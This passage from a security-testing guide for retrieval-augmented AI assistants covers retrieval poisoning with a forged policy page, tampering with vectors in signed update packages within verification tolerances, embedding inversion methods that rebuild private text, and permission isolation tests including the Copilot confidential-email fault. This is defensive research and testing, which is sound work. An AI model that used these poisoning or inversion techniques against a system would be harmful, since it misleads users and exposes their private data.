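| Harmless page added | 60 | 2 |
| False page in its place | 60 | 31 |
| Same false page, newer model | 60 | 7 |
| False page deleted, newer model | 5 | 2 |

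The harmless page didn't change the number of false answers, so displacement of the real policy can't explain the rise to 31. About 30 of those answers came from the 60 questions that retrieved the false page, and about one came from the other 40. The false page still reached 60 prompts after the model upgrade, so the report should list the retrieval flaw as open. The difference between seven false answers and two is small enough to need a confidence interval (explained in the section on agent hijacking tests).

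Clean-up needs its own check because, as the last row shows, the system still retrieves the deleted page for five questions, perhaps from a cache, even though the answers have returned to the baseline. Code words like those in the ingestion test let the tester find remnants of the page in the index, the caches and any stored conversations before running the clean questions again. The tester should then repeat the whole test for the mailbox, and with five planted documents instead of one.

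## Vectors that do not match their text: the signed update experiment

A reviewer who read the firm's wiki could have found the forged travel policy and removed it. An attacker who controls the stored vectors can leave every text unchanged, so a reviewer would find nothing wrong. The search compares only vectors, so it will return the canteen menu for a question about hotels if the menu's stored vector matches the question's vector closely enough.

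In *Signed but Steerable*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) measured this attack on assistants that run without a network connection, for example at industrial or military sites. These assistants receive new knowledge in update packages that contain both text and ready-made vectors. Both researchers are affiliated with securagen.ai, which funded the work and develops commercial software in this area. They have released their code and data, so others can check the results.

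### What the signature covers

Each package contains text chunks, their vectors and a manifest file that lists the package's contents and changes. In the researchers' earlier study, *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (2026), the manifest held hashes of the corpus and its index. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file changes. The publisher signs the manifest with a private key, and the device checks the signature and recomputes the hashes.

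The signature therefore covers the exact bytes of the text and the vectors, so changing either after signing invalidates it. It doesn't guarantee that each vector encodes its text. If the publisher signs a package in which the canteen menu has a vector for hotel prices, the signature is still valid.

Packages include vectors because small devices compute them slowly. In the earlier study, a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, took about 29 minutes to embed 950 passages but only about 4.5 milliseconds to verify the signed package. A verifier that checked only signatures and hashes let through six of nine attacks on the update process. A stricter verifier stopped all nine by also checking version numbers, expiry dates, revoked keys and compatibility with the installed embedding model, but it didn't compare vectors with text either.

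The attacker in *Signed but Steerable* is a compromised publisher, an insider with a signing key, or someone who can write to a vector store. They know the embedding model, which is public, and every text they ship passes content review. The strongest attacker also knows the user's exact question, while a weaker one knows only other questions about the same passage. The study leaves out attacks that alter the model or the structure of the index.

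### Why a tolerance helps the attacker

The device can check for mismatches by embedding each text again and comparing the result with the shipped vector. Correctly computed vectors differ slightly between machines, so the check has to allow some deviation, and an attacker can alter a vector by up to that amount without failing the check.

In the three-document example from the first section, the clerk's question is 16.3° from the travel policy and 36.9° from the board memo, so the policy leads by 20.6°. If the check accepts vectors up to 2.6° from the recomputed one, an attacker can only bring the memo to within 34.3° of the question, and the policy still ranks first. With a tolerance of 25.3°, the attacker can bring the memo to within 11.6° and rank it above the policy.

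In general, an attacker can replace the top result for a question when:

θ(wrong) − θ(right) < arccos τ

Here θ(right) is the angle between the question and the correct chunk, θ(wrong) is the angle between the question and the nearest incorrect chunk, and τ is the lowest cosine similarity that the check accepts. The left side is the question's margin. An owner can compute the margins from honest vectors and a log of real questions, without running an attack. For 300 questions, this prediction matched simulated attacks exactly.

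Margins are much smaller in a real corpus than in the example. On SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, the median margin was 5.2° with the embedding model BGE-M3 and 7.4° with a smaller one, MiniLM. Medians in four other collections ranged from 2.1° to 7.2°. The table gives the share of SQuAD questions for which an attacker could replace the top result.

| Lowest accepted similarity | Angle | BGE-M3 | MiniLM | Attacker doesn't know the exact question (BGE-M3, MiniLM) |
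|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99999976 | 0.04° | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.05%, 0.03% |
| 0.999 | 2.6° | 24.6% | 16.8% | 4.5%, 2.3% |
| 0.99 | 8.1° | 74.9% | 54.7% | 21.7%, 10.2% |
| 0.904 | 25.3° | 100% | 98.4% | 81.2%, 44.0% |

The first row is the deviation between two types of processor running the same model. The last row is the tolerance that accepted 99.9% of honest MiniLM vectors when the Raspberry Pi computed them with 8-bit integers, a common way to save time. The researchers didn't measure the 8-bit deviation for BGE-M3 and used the same angle.

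These percentages exclude questions for which the correct passage didn't initially rank first (22% of all questions for BGE-M3 and 30% for MiniLM). Each question is also considered separately, so a single altered package might not capture all of them.

### The effect on answers

To measure the harm, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis ran a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, on the Raspberry Pi and asked it 100 questions whose answers were in the corpus. For each question, they added a note stating that the corpus didn't contain the requested information. They gave the note a vector meant to bring it into the top three results while staying within the check's tolerance.

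| Vector check | Note in the top three | Correct answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | None | 75% | 13% |
| Similarity of at least 0.999 | 2% | 74% | 13% |
| Similarity of at least 0.904 | 94% | 39% | 50% |

The 0.999 check stopped almost all of these attacks, although the earlier table lists a quarter of BGE-M3 questions as exposed at that level. The table's rate is higher because the attacker there could promote whichever wrong passage was already closest. In this experiment, the attacker had to promote one particular note on an unrelated subject, which required a larger rotation. The result also assumes that a reviewer would approve the note, though a careful reviewer might reject it.

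### Embedding a sample again

A tester can run the basic check on any store that keeps its text. They draw chunks at random, embed the text with the declared model, and compare the results with the stored vectors. The settings must also match, including the length at which the model cuts off long texts, or unaltered chunks will look altered. Before choosing a tolerance, the tester embeds some trusted text on both machines and measures how far the vectors differ.

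Rounding causes only small differences. *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems* (2025) reports identical vectors from five runs of the same configuration. Assuming the vectors have length 1, changing from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers moved them by about 0.03°, or about 0.4° with a coarser 16-bit format. *Valori* (2025) compared vectors for the same text on two types of processor. All five coordinates examined differed slightly, but the cosine similarity stayed above 0.9999. Eight-bit computation is less predictable, because a text's vector can depend on which other texts the model processes in the same batch.

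No tolerance can make up for using the wrong model. When *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems* compared three embedding models, any two had only about half of their top 50 documents in common. If the owner can't identify the exact model version behind the stored vectors, the tester should report that as a finding and have the corpus re-embedded.

The sample size depends on how many altered chunks the tester wants to be able to find. The earlier formula for repeated attack runs also works here: if a share s of the chunks is altered, a random sample of n includes at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. It assumes that the store is much larger than the sample. With one altered chunk among 10,000, the formula gives about 30,000 draws, but a tester who never draws the same chunk twice needs only 9,500. The table allows for this:

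| Altered chunks among 10,000 | Sample needed for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|
| 500 | 59 |
| 100 | 294 |
| 10 | About 2,590 |
| 1 | 9,500 |

A sample of 300 is therefore enough to find widespread tampering, or an accident such as a half-finished change of embedding model. It is a poor defence against a targeted attack, which needs only one altered vector per question. The numbers also hold only if the check flags every altered vector in the sample, but an altered vector within the tolerance passes even if the tester examines all 10,000.

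To look for targeted attacks, the tester can choose chunks by their effect on search results. At the firm, they could run 100 questions about payments and re-embed every chunk the search returns, at most 500 if it returns five per question. They should also check the documents containing the correct answers, since an attacker might have moved those vectors away from the questions to keep them out of the results.

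### Checking compressed vectors

Many vector stores save space by compressing vectors, which moves them much further than rounding does. A check that compares a fresh embedding with the stored version has to tolerate the compression error. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis set the tolerance just wide enough to accept every honest vector and calculated how many questions this left exposed across five collections and two models:

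| Storage format | Largest error in an honest vector | Exposed questions |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit numbers | 0.03° | 0–5.2% |
| 8-bit codes | 0.35–0.56° | 2–14.5% |
| 4-bit codes | 5.8–9.6° | 55–89% |
| Product quantisation | 23–40° | 99.7–100% |
| One bit per coordinate | 41–47° | 100% |

Product quantisation cuts a vector into pieces and replaces each piece with the number of the closest entry in a fixed list, the codebook. The researchers attacked such an index, built with the open-source library FAISS from 57,638 financial documents. All 60 altered vectors passed the tolerance check, and the attacker's document ranked first for 25% of the 60 target questions. The rate is below the predicted 100% partly because the researchers promoted a document that started between 11th and 60th place, while the prediction is for promoting the closest wrong document.

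The proposed solution is for the verifier to embed the text, compress the result with a codebook from a trusted source, and require the stored codes to match its own. Compression usually removes small differences between machines because both values round to the same code. When a value lies almost exactly between two codes, the verifier accepts either one. It then overwrites the stored codes with its own, so an attacker gains nothing from these borderline cases.

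With 8-bit codes, requiring an exact match wrongly rejected about 1% of honest MiniLM vectors and 9% of honest BGE-M3 vectors. With the allowance for borderline values, the check accepted every honest vector on a desktop computer, an Apple laptop and the Raspberry Pi. But the researchers set the size of the allowance to get this result on these same samples, so the false alarm rate could be higher on other data. The check detected all 60 altered vectors from the FAISS attack.

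Embedding takes the most computation. With MiniLM, the Raspberry Pi took 73 seconds to re-embed the whole test corpus, or 42 seconds with 8-bit integers. Checking eight chunks per second while the language model was answering slowed the model by 23% to 31%, so it is better to check when the device is idle.

A device that can embed the whole corpus could also discard the shipped vectors and use its own. This gives the same protection, but nobody learns of any tampering with the package unless the device compares the two sets first. The 29 minutes in the earlier study were for BGE-M3, so an owner who chooses a smaller model may not need shipped vectors, though search quality would be somewhat lower.

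### What the products check

*VectorSmuggle* (Wanger, 2026) surveyed seven widely used vector stores: Qdrant, Pinecone, Weaviate, Milvus, Chroma, pgvector and FAISS. None had a built-in way to check the integrity of vectors, detect unusual vectors at ingestion, or prove where a vector came from. The survey relies on the vendors' documentation as of May 2026 and doesn't cover controls that an owner may have added.

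Wanger proposes a defence called VectorPin and publishes it as open-source software. When the embedding service creates a vector, it signs a small record containing the model's name and hashes of the text and the vector. A later check can detect a changed vector, replaced text or an unknown key. Checking a hash takes much less computation than embedding the text again, and it needs no tolerance threshold because even a tiny change to the vector produces a different hash. The check needs the original vector, so it would presumably fail in a store that keeps only a compressed version.

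VectorPin protects vectors only after an honest service has signed them. An attacker who steals the key can sign any vector, and an attacker who controls the embedding service can make it sign a bad vector, as in *Signed but Steerable*. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026) cites a similar result for false numerical claims in text, where an insider with valid signing credentials succeeded as often as with no defence. A record also remains valid if someone copies it to another collection with its text and vector, unless the owner includes the collection and record names in an optional field.

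Signatures and re-embedding therefore detect different attacks. A tester can check both by changing one vector after signing, which should make signature verification fail, and then signing a mismatched vector with a valid test key, which only re-embedding can catch.

### Which systems face this risk

The risk is greatest where someone else supplies the vectors, such as when an offline device receives a package or an application loads a public dataset with ready-made embeddings. In *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) added malicious vectors to three such datasets. At least one malicious vector appeared in the top ten results for 94% to 99% of queries, even though the researchers didn't know the queries in advance.

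A company that embeds its own documents, as the firm does for its assistant, avoids the problem at ingestion, but an attacker with write access to the store could still change the vectors later. The firm's tester should repeat the comparison after restoring a backup or copying the index to another site, because both bring in vectors that the embedding service has not freshly computed. Re-embedding does not protect against a forged travel policy added to the wiki, because the page's vector matches its false text.

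## Recovering text from stored embeddings

The checks in the last section compare a stored vector with its text. A thief who has copied only the vectors would have to reconstruct the text from them. Researchers call reconstructing text from vectors embedding inversion.

A thief who copies the firm's whole database doesn't need to invert the embeddings, because the database stores the text beside the vectors. Inversion matters when the thief gets the vectors without the text. This can happen when owners send only vectors to a hosted search service and keep the documents themselves, as *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) describes, or when a stolen backup contains only the index file.

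A vector can remain on disk even after its text is deleted. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) deleted 500 of 5,000 records from a Chroma database. Searches no longer returned the deleted records, but the researchers could still read all 500 vectors from the index file on disk. The firm's deletion test would have missed these vectors because it only runs searches on the index and the cache.

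### From loose words to sentences

In *Information Leakage in Embedding Models* (2020), Song and Raghunathan recovered 50% to 70% of a text's words from its embedding, but not their order. They could also identify a text's author after training on a handful of labelled vectors, an attack that could expose whoever wrote an anonymous complaint.

Words recovered from an embedding may reveal little. *Sentence Embedding Leaks More Information than You Expect* (2023) gives an example in which earlier attacks returned mostly punctuation and common words such as "the". The paper's own method trains a language model to write a whole sentence from the embedding. All five of its reconstructions of the example included "love plants", and three included "environmental activist".

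Three measures recur in these experiments. Exact match is the share of texts that the attack reproduces perfectly. Token F1 measures how many words or word parts the original and recovered texts share, in any order. BLEU also rewards matching sequences of up to four words. Token F1 and BLEU run from 0 to 100 here.

Morris and colleagues tested the 2020 and 2023 methods on 32-token passages. Neither method reproduced a single passage exactly, and their BLEU scores were only 0.3 and 1.0, so their token F1 scores of 51 and 47 don't mean that they recovered half the text.

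### Guess, embed, compare, correct

Morris and colleagues' own method, Vec2Text, checks each guess against the stolen vector:

1. A language model trained for this purpose turns the stolen vector into a first guess at the text.
2. The attacker embeds the guess with the embedding model that the victim used.
3. The attacker subtracts the guess's vector from the stolen one.
4. A second trained model receives both vectors, their difference and the guess, and writes a corrected text.
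5. The attacker repeats steps 2 to 4 until the vectors match or stop getting closer.

One example of text recovered from an embedding was a sentence about the painter Nabo Gass, born on 25 August 1954 in Ebingen. The first guess had the right name but the wrong birth date and town, and its embedding had a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the target. The second guess had the right year but the wrong day and town, and its similarity was 0.99. The fourth guess was exact. A similarity of 0.99 is therefore weak evidence that a date or place is correct.

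Most of Vec2Text's accuracy comes from embedding each guess. In one comparison, it recovered 52% of passages exactly after 50 rounds, while a version that never embedded its guesses recovered 4.2%.

The table gives the best results for two older embedding models, the public GTR and OpenAI's ada-002. The results on Wikipedia and web passages come from a fuller search that kept several candidate texts at each round.

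| Texts | Embedding model | Length in tokens | Exact match | BLEU | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia passages | GTR | 32 | 92% | 97.3 | 99 |
| Web passages | ada-002 | 32 | 61% | 83.4 | 96 |
| Web passages | ada-002 | 81 | 8% | 55.0 | 84 |
| Clinical notes | GTR | 32 | 26% | 55.6 | 81 |

Morris and colleagues tested Vec2Text on clinical notes from MIMIC-III, a database of hospital records with patients' names removed. Other researchers had inserted invented names into the notes, and Vec2Text recovered 89% of the full names. It recovered general words such as "arrived" better than specific ones such as "hypoxic", so a thief might learn who a note was about without learning exactly what was wrong with them. The experiment favoured the attacker, because Morris and colleagues cut every note to 32 tokens and kept only those that contained a name.

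### Longer chunks and unfamiliar subjects

Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, repeated the experiments with the published inversion models. On texts like those in the training data, they recovered 94% of the Wikipedia passages and 8.1% of the 81-token web passages exactly, almost the same rates as in the original experiments.

The attack worked less well in other conditions. An inversion model trained on texts of up to 128 tokens recovered only 4.8% of 32-token web passages. Morris and colleagues got the original 61% with a model trained for that length, but they hadn't released it. On unfamiliar biomedical texts of about 127 tokens, Seputis and colleagues measured a BLEU score of 8.6, compared with 22.8 in the original work. They suspect that differences in model versions and sample sizes explain part of the gap.

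The firm's chunks are a few hundred words long, and Morris and colleagues tested no text longer than 128 tokens. Employees' questions are much shorter. Vec2Text recovered 66% of questions from the website Quora exactly. Those questions averaged 16 tokens, and the replication's BLEU score on them was nearly identical to the original study's. If a cache or log keeps the vectors of recent questions, those vectors may reveal more than the document index does.

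Very short secrets are also at risk. Seputis and colleagues embedded passwords from a real leak. With the inversion model for ada-002, they recovered 36% of the easy passwords, 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones. With the model for GTR, they recovered none. Each password was the entire text, so the result doesn't show whether a password in the middle of a long support ticket could be recovered.

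Chakraborttii and colleagues used an existing Vec2Text model on the vectors of deleted records. From 98 biographies of living people, they recovered 25.5% of the names and 46.4% of the places. Some of these could have been lucky guesses, or details that also appeared in records still in the store. When the researchers chose 50 deleted records whose names and places appeared nowhere else, they recovered names or places from nine.

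Their medical results varied widely. In one set of synthetic patient records, they recovered every age and gender marker, but gender can often be guessed correctly, and synthetic records tend to follow a template. On 100 real intensive-care notes from MIMIC-III, which are full of doctors' shorthand, the reconstructions had almost nothing in common with the originals. The 89% recovery of names from short notes is therefore not representative of medical records in general.

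Newer commercial embedding models haven't removed the risk for short texts. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained Vec2Text on OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters. It recovered 47% of health-related requests, 25% of general requests, 14% of Wikipedia passages and 10% of code snippets, when differences in capitalization were ignored. Training took about 62 hours on five graphics processors. The researchers allowed only five rounds of correction, so an attacker who ran more might do better. But many health questions share an opening such as "What are the symptoms of", and the experiment had no control to show how much a language model would guess without the vector.

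Splitting a document into chunks doesn't necessarily isolate the chunks from one another. Mu and colleagues describe an attack that combines several vectors retrieved for one multi-step question, using each as a clue to the text behind the others.

### What the attacker needs to know

Vec2Text requires access to the model that produced the stored embeddings, both to generate five million training pairs of texts and vectors and to check each guess. Access is easy to get when the model is public or for sale. Morris and colleagues estimated that embedding the training texts with OpenAI would cost $35. An attacker may not need to be told which model was used, because the number of coordinates in each vector narrows the choice. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small produces 1,536 coordinates by default, and Mistral's mistral-embed produces 1,024.

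Later methods need fewer pairs. *LAGO* (2025), which extends inversion across languages, reports that earlier attacks typically used between 8,000 and five million of the victim's embeddings. *ALGEN* (2025) trains a text generator on public documents and the attacker's own embedding model, then uses a small sample to learn a linear conversion from the victim's vectors to the attacker's. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes a newer method, Zero2Text, that starts with no pairs and learns the conversion while it queries the victim's model.

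*Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) presents ZSinvert, a method that avoids training a new inversion model for each embedding model. A language model proposes next words, and the attacker keeps those that bring the text's embedding closest to the target. A separate correction model then revises the text. On 32-token web passages, token F1 was between 50 and 60, and each passage took 90 seconds. The published settings imply more than 250,000 embeddings per passage, so after about 20 passages the total exceeds the five million needed to train Vec2Text.

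On emails from the energy company Enron, ZSinvert's leakage rate was above 80% for every embedding model tested. But the researchers counted a leak whenever GPT-4 judged that the reconstruction revealed any information about the email, which could include its general subject.

All of these methods need to query the victim's embedding model, but *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents one that doesn't. Two embedding models assign unrelated coordinates to the same text, so their vectors can't be compared directly, but the distances between texts should be similar in both models. *mini-vec2vec* (2025), a follow-up that uses linear translation, gives the example of "I love your dog" and "I love my cat", whose similarity should be about the same in any good model.

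Jha and colleagues' program, vec2vec, uses this shared geometry to translate vectors from an unknown model into the space of a known one. It trains on two collections of vectors from different texts. Training rewards translated vectors that are hard to distinguish from the known model's own, match the originals when translated back, and preserve the distances between the original vectors. The attacker can then apply inversion methods made for the known model to the translated vectors.

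When the researchers translated vectors between embedding models built on different base models, the translated vector's closest match among 8,192 candidates was the correct one for 82% to 100% of Wikipedia texts and 1% to 60% of medical records. They also tried to identify diseases in the records by comparing the translated vectors with 2,673 disease descriptions. At least one of the ten closest descriptions was correct for 9% to 36% of records, compared with 3% to 20% without translation.

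The attack could still reconstruct full text only crudely. It turned an email to someone called John about trades for 1 March 2002 into a fragment about future transactions and "John G". GPT-4o judged that, for the best pair of models, the reconstructions revealed information about 80% of 50 Enron emails.

| Method | Queries to the victim's embedding model | Pairs of texts and vectors | What it recovered |
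|---|---|---|---|
| Vec2Text | Yes | Five million, which the attacker can produce | Many short texts exactly |
| ALGEN | Yes | A small sample | Approximate text |
| ZSinvert | Yes | None for the victim's model | About half the words of short texts |
| vec2vec with inversion | No | None, but many stolen vectors | Subjects and some details |

The vec2vec method needs many stolen vectors to work well. With 50,000 from the unknown model, it worked almost as well as with a million, but with 10,000 the rate of correct matches fell to 1%. In the main experiments, both sets of training texts also came from the same source, whereas a thief would have to find public texts that resemble the victim's. Keeping the embedding model secret may therefore protect a small store for now, but it is a poor defence if the store is large or uses a popular model that the thief can guess.

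### Noise and compression

An owner can add a small random number to each coordinate before storing a vector. Morris and colleagues measured how this affects Vec2Text and search quality across a range of public collections. Their search score, from 0 to 1, measures how well the first ten results are ranked. The angles in the table are calculated for GTR's 768 coordinates, assuming vectors of length 1.

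| Noise level | Typical change in angle | Search score | BLEU of the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0° | 0.302 | 80.4 |
| 0.001 | 1.6° | 0.302 | 72.3 |
| 0.01 | 15.5° | 0.296 | 10.3 |
| 0.1 | 70° | 0.002 | 0.1 |

Noise at a level of 0.01 reduces the search score by only 2% and BLEU by 87%, but this version of Vec2Text had trained only on clean vectors. An attacker who expects noise could train on noisy ones. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov report that ZSinvert remains effective at the same noise level. Even when BLEU is low, an attacker may still learn a text's general subject.

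Noise also conflicts with the tampering check in the last section. A verifier that re-embeds the text would have to accept deviations of more than 15°, and a tolerance of about half that already exposed most questions to attack. The owner could avoid this by generating the noise from a secret key, so the verifier can reproduce it.

*Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2026) proposes adding more noise to the dimensions that carry information the user marks as private and less to the others. This could preserve more search quality, but the user has to know in advance what is sensitive.

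Compression has a similar effect. When Seputis and colleagues stored GTR vectors as 8-bit numbers, BLEU scores on five collections fell from 36–63 to 16–27, while the search score changed by no more than 0.005. The drop in BLEU is surprisingly large, because 8-bit codes moved vectors by only about half a degree in the signed update experiments, and noise that turned vectors by 1.6° barely hindered Vec2Text. The result may depend on the compression or inversion model used, and Seputis and colleagues warn that an attacker could train on compressed vectors.

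*Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) describes a defence that multiplies every vector by a secret number. Multiplying by a positive number changes a vector's length but not its direction, so a thief can recover normalised embeddings by dividing each vector by its length.

### What encryption protects

Encryption makes stored vectors look random to anyone without the key. It protects the vectors on a stolen disk or backup against every inversion method, including future ones, provided the thief doesn't also get the key. Future methods matter because a thief can keep unencrypted vectors until a better attack appears.

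Encryption can also make deletion effective. When Chakraborttii and colleagues encrypted vectors and then destroyed the key, they recovered nothing. They warn that an ordinary delete command in SQLite, a small database program, may leave the key readable on disk. The tester therefore looks for keys in the database files and backups.

Encrypting stored files doesn't protect against someone who logs in to the running database, because the software decrypts the vectors to search them. It also doesn't protect against a hosting company that holds the key, or stop the assistant from disclosing text in its answers, which the next section covers.

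### A reconstruction test for the firm

The firm's original plan gave the tester two days and 100 vectors from a backup, and counted one recovered name or payment amount as a failure. That rule needs a baseline, because if the finance director's name appears in half the invoices, an attacker could guess it without using the vector.

Suppose the firm also caches the vectors of recent questions. The tester takes 100 questions and 100 payment emails from the test copy, with lengths typical of the real system. Each text contains one invented name and one random amount, and none of the texts appears in the inversion model's training data.

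The tester first assumes that the thief knows the embedding model and can query it, then repeats the test assuming that the thief has only the vectors. The tester reports the method, the number of vectors available, the training time and the number of correction rounds, because the failure of a low-effort attack is weak evidence that a determined thief would also fail.

For the baseline, the tester gives each text the vector of another text of the same type and repeats the attack. Anything the attack still recovers correctly comes from guessing or patterns common to all the texts. Elaasar and Lopes list this baseline among the controls their experiment lacked.

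Names and amounts need their own score, because word overlap can be misleading. If the original is "Pay Delgado 4200 by Friday", the reconstruction "Pay Salgado 2400 by Friday" shares three of five words and has an F1 of 60, but gets both the name and the amount wrong. The fragment "Delgado 4200" has an F1 of only 57 and reveals both. The tester counts only complete names and exact amounts, and also records how many false ones the attack produced, since a thief can't easily tell them from the real ones.

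Here are some invented results from the first run:

| Texts | Names with the right vector | Names with a swapped vector | Amounts with the right vector | Amounts with a swapped vector | F1 with the right vector | F1 with a swapped vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 cached questions | 64 | 3 | 41 | 0 | 88 | 22 |
| 100 payment emails | 14 | 11 | 2 | 0 | 47 | 39 |

The cached questions clearly fail, and the firm could fix this by deleting their vectors sooner or encrypting them under a separate key. For the emails, the three extra names could be chance, but the two amounts are less likely to be, because a random payment amount is almost impossible to guess. The emails therefore fail too.

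## Keeping users' documents apart in a shared index

Customers first reported to Microsoft on 21 January 2026 that Copilot Chat was processing emails marked Confidential, despite their organisations' policies to keep such emails out of Copilot. In an advisory on 3 February, Microsoft attributed the problem to a code error that affected only the Sent Items and Drafts folders, according to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). Microsoft was rolling out a fix by 10 February.

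The failed control was a data loss prevention policy, a rule that blocks certain uses of content with a given label. The permission check, which controls who can read each email, kept working. Shrivastava (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Chat exposes confidential emails of users*, relays Microsoft's statement that the fault gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorised to see. The NHS, whose support site had carried a notice about the fault, said that only the people who wrote the emails could access them. On this evidence, no user saw another user's email. Both organisations had reasons to play the fault down, but the two affected folders hold a user's own messages, which supports their accounts.

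An assistant that serves many people needs permissions that stop one user from seeing another's files, and it may also need limits on what it does with text a user is allowed to retrieve. Copilot's permissions worked but its limits failed, so a tester has to check the two separately.

### Copying permissions to chunks

The system that holds a file keeps a list of the people and groups who may open it. Copying the file doesn't copy this list, so the connector has to copy it separately, and the ingestion software has to attach it to every chunk. Some files inherit their list from their folder. A connector that reads only the file's own list may find it empty, and the software might treat an empty list as allowing access to nobody or to everybody.

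To control access, a chunk can store either the name of a group or the names of its members. If the firm's payroll chunks are marked "finance", the application looks up the user's groups for each question, and a person who leaves the finance group loses access at the next lookup. If the chunks list twelve employees by name, the software has to rewrite all of those chunks when someone leaves. The application can also check each result against the source system's permissions at query time. This check uses current permissions but delays every question, and the assistant can't safely show anything while the source system is down.

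An index that accurately copies the source's permissions also copies any mistakes in them. John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, explains that Copilot shows employees only what they have permission to see, but that many have access to far more than anyone intended through public links, sites shared with the whole company and old group memberships. Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity sells monitoring for AI agents, told John that it had seen many cases of agents revealing material information to employees, though he gave no count. He argues that companies used to rely on the effort of searching to deter nosy employees, who would give up after an hour of opening folders, whereas an assistant searches them all at once.

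The tester should report two kinds of finding. The first is a chunk whose permissions differ from those of its source file, which is a fault in the assistant. The second is a file that too many people can open, such as a redundancy plan in a folder shared with the whole company. That fault is in the folder's permissions, but the assistant makes it much easier to exploit. To look for the second kind, the tester signs in as a new employee with no special access and searches for salaries, dismissals and passwords.

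### Separate indexes or a filter

| Design | Advantage | Cost | Mistake that would expose a document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate index for each tenant or role | A search can't return a chunk that its index doesn't contain | More indexes to maintain, and duplicates of files that several roles need | The application opens the wrong index, or ingestion puts a file in the wrong one |
| One index, filter before search | The user gets a full set of permitted results | A strict filter can make approximate search slow or cause it to miss chunks | A query lacks the condition, or a chunk has the wrong metadata |
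| One index, filter after search | It works with any vector store | The user may get few results or none | One route skips the filter, or a log stores the unfiltered results |

Chibueze and Goriola, in *Securing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems in the Cloud*, describe choosing separate indexes for a manufacturer whose technicians needed different subjects depending on their role. They report that this added complexity but made it impossible for users to reach forbidden documents through clever prompting. That holds only if the application always opens the right index. Clever prompting shouldn't affect which index it opens, but an ordinary bug could.

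Filtering after the search has a cost that a short calculation makes clear. Suppose a clerk may read 10% of the chunks, and permission is independent of rank, so that a chunk near the top of the results is no more likely to be readable than any other. The search returns five chunks. Each has a 0.9 chance of being forbidden, so the chance that the filter leaves none is:

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

The clerk would get no documents for 59% of questions, even if the index held dozens of relevant chunks the clerk may read. The system can compensate by retrieving more chunks, but it would need 29 for a 95% chance of at least one readable result, and 89 for a 95% chance of five. About 80 of those 89 chunks would be forbidden, and they would all pass through the application's memory on every question. If the application logs its raw search results, its logs would contain the forbidden chunks too. Chibueze and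 Goriola found in early testing that detailed logs of prompts and responses exposed more than they had intended.

A user's permission to read a chunk usually correlates with the chunk's rank. A sales clerk asks mostly about sales, so more of the top results will be readable than the calculation suggests. If the same clerk asks about redundancies, all five results may come from the personnel department's files, and filtering them after the search leaves nothing. A vector search normally returns the nearest chunks however distant they are, so the clerk can infer that the nearest ones were forbidden. If the system filtered before searching, the clerk would get five loosely related chunks whether or not a redundancy plan existed.

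Separate indexes are safer for customers that are separate companies, because the companies have no documents in common and a single missing filter condition in a shared index would mix their data. Departments of one firm share too many files for separate indexes to be practical, so a shared index with a filter applied before the search suits them better.

### Planting a marker

An isolation test needs two accounts that should have no access to each other's documents. In a hosted product they would belong to two different tenants, and at the firm they could belong to an employee in finance and one in sales. Using the finance account, the tester adds a document about an invented subject, such as the repainting of an observatory, and includes a random code in the text.

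As in the ingestion test, the code identifies the document, and the invented subject makes the chunk easy to find. A vector search for the code alone could miss the chunk even with no filter in place, because the embedding of a random string may not be close to anything in particular.

1. As the finance employee, the tester searches for the observatory and confirms that the marker comes back.
2. As the sales employee, the tester runs the same search directly on the index, asking for 100 results instead of the usual five, and looks for the code.
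3. Still as the sales employee, the tester asks the assistant about the observatory in several wordings, then checks the answer, the list of sources, any file previews and the logged prompt.
4. The tester repeats the test in the other direction, with a marker in the sales files.

The direct search can miss a leak because the assistant may use a service account with wider access than the user's, or repeat text from a cache. If the marker appears in the assistant's answer but not in the direct search results, the tester can check for a cause like these.

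A single marker tests only one route. Office365ITPros checked Microsoft's policy by putting an invented project name in a labelled email, and found that the policy worked, but Microsoft had already fixed the fault by then. Office365ITPros also notes that confidential messages do end up in Sent Items, so that folder was an obvious place to test. A marker in the inbox would have missed the fault. The tester therefore plants a different marker in every source, folder type and file format, and searches for each one through every interface, including any mobile app or API.

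### Revoked permissions, deleted files and caches

A system can pass the marker test on Monday and fail it on Tuesday, after someone changes a permission. Each type of change reaches the index in a different way:

| Change in the source system | What the retrieval system has to update |
|---|---|
| An employee leaves a group | The group list that the application looks up, or every chunk that names the employee |
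| The owner restricts a file | The metadata of all the file's chunks |
| Someone restricts the folder | The metadata of every file inside it, though none of the files may have a new modification date |
| Someone deletes a file | The chunks, and any copies in caches and stored conversations |

A connector that looks only for recently edited files could miss the third change. The tester uses a separate marker for each change and searches for it at set times, such as one minute, ten minutes, an hour and a day later. The tester reports the longest delay, because a dismissed employee could keep using their old access for that long.

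The order of the searches matters when testing a cache, because a cache can only leak what it has already stored. The finance employee asks about the observatory first, so that the cache stores the results or the finished answer. The sales employee then asks the same question in the same words and again in slightly different ones, because some caches return a stored answer to any question with a similar embedding. If the cache looks up answers by the question alone, the sales employee receives the finance answer without the permission filter running. To check revocation, the tester has one employee ask a question, removes that employee's access, and has them ask it again.

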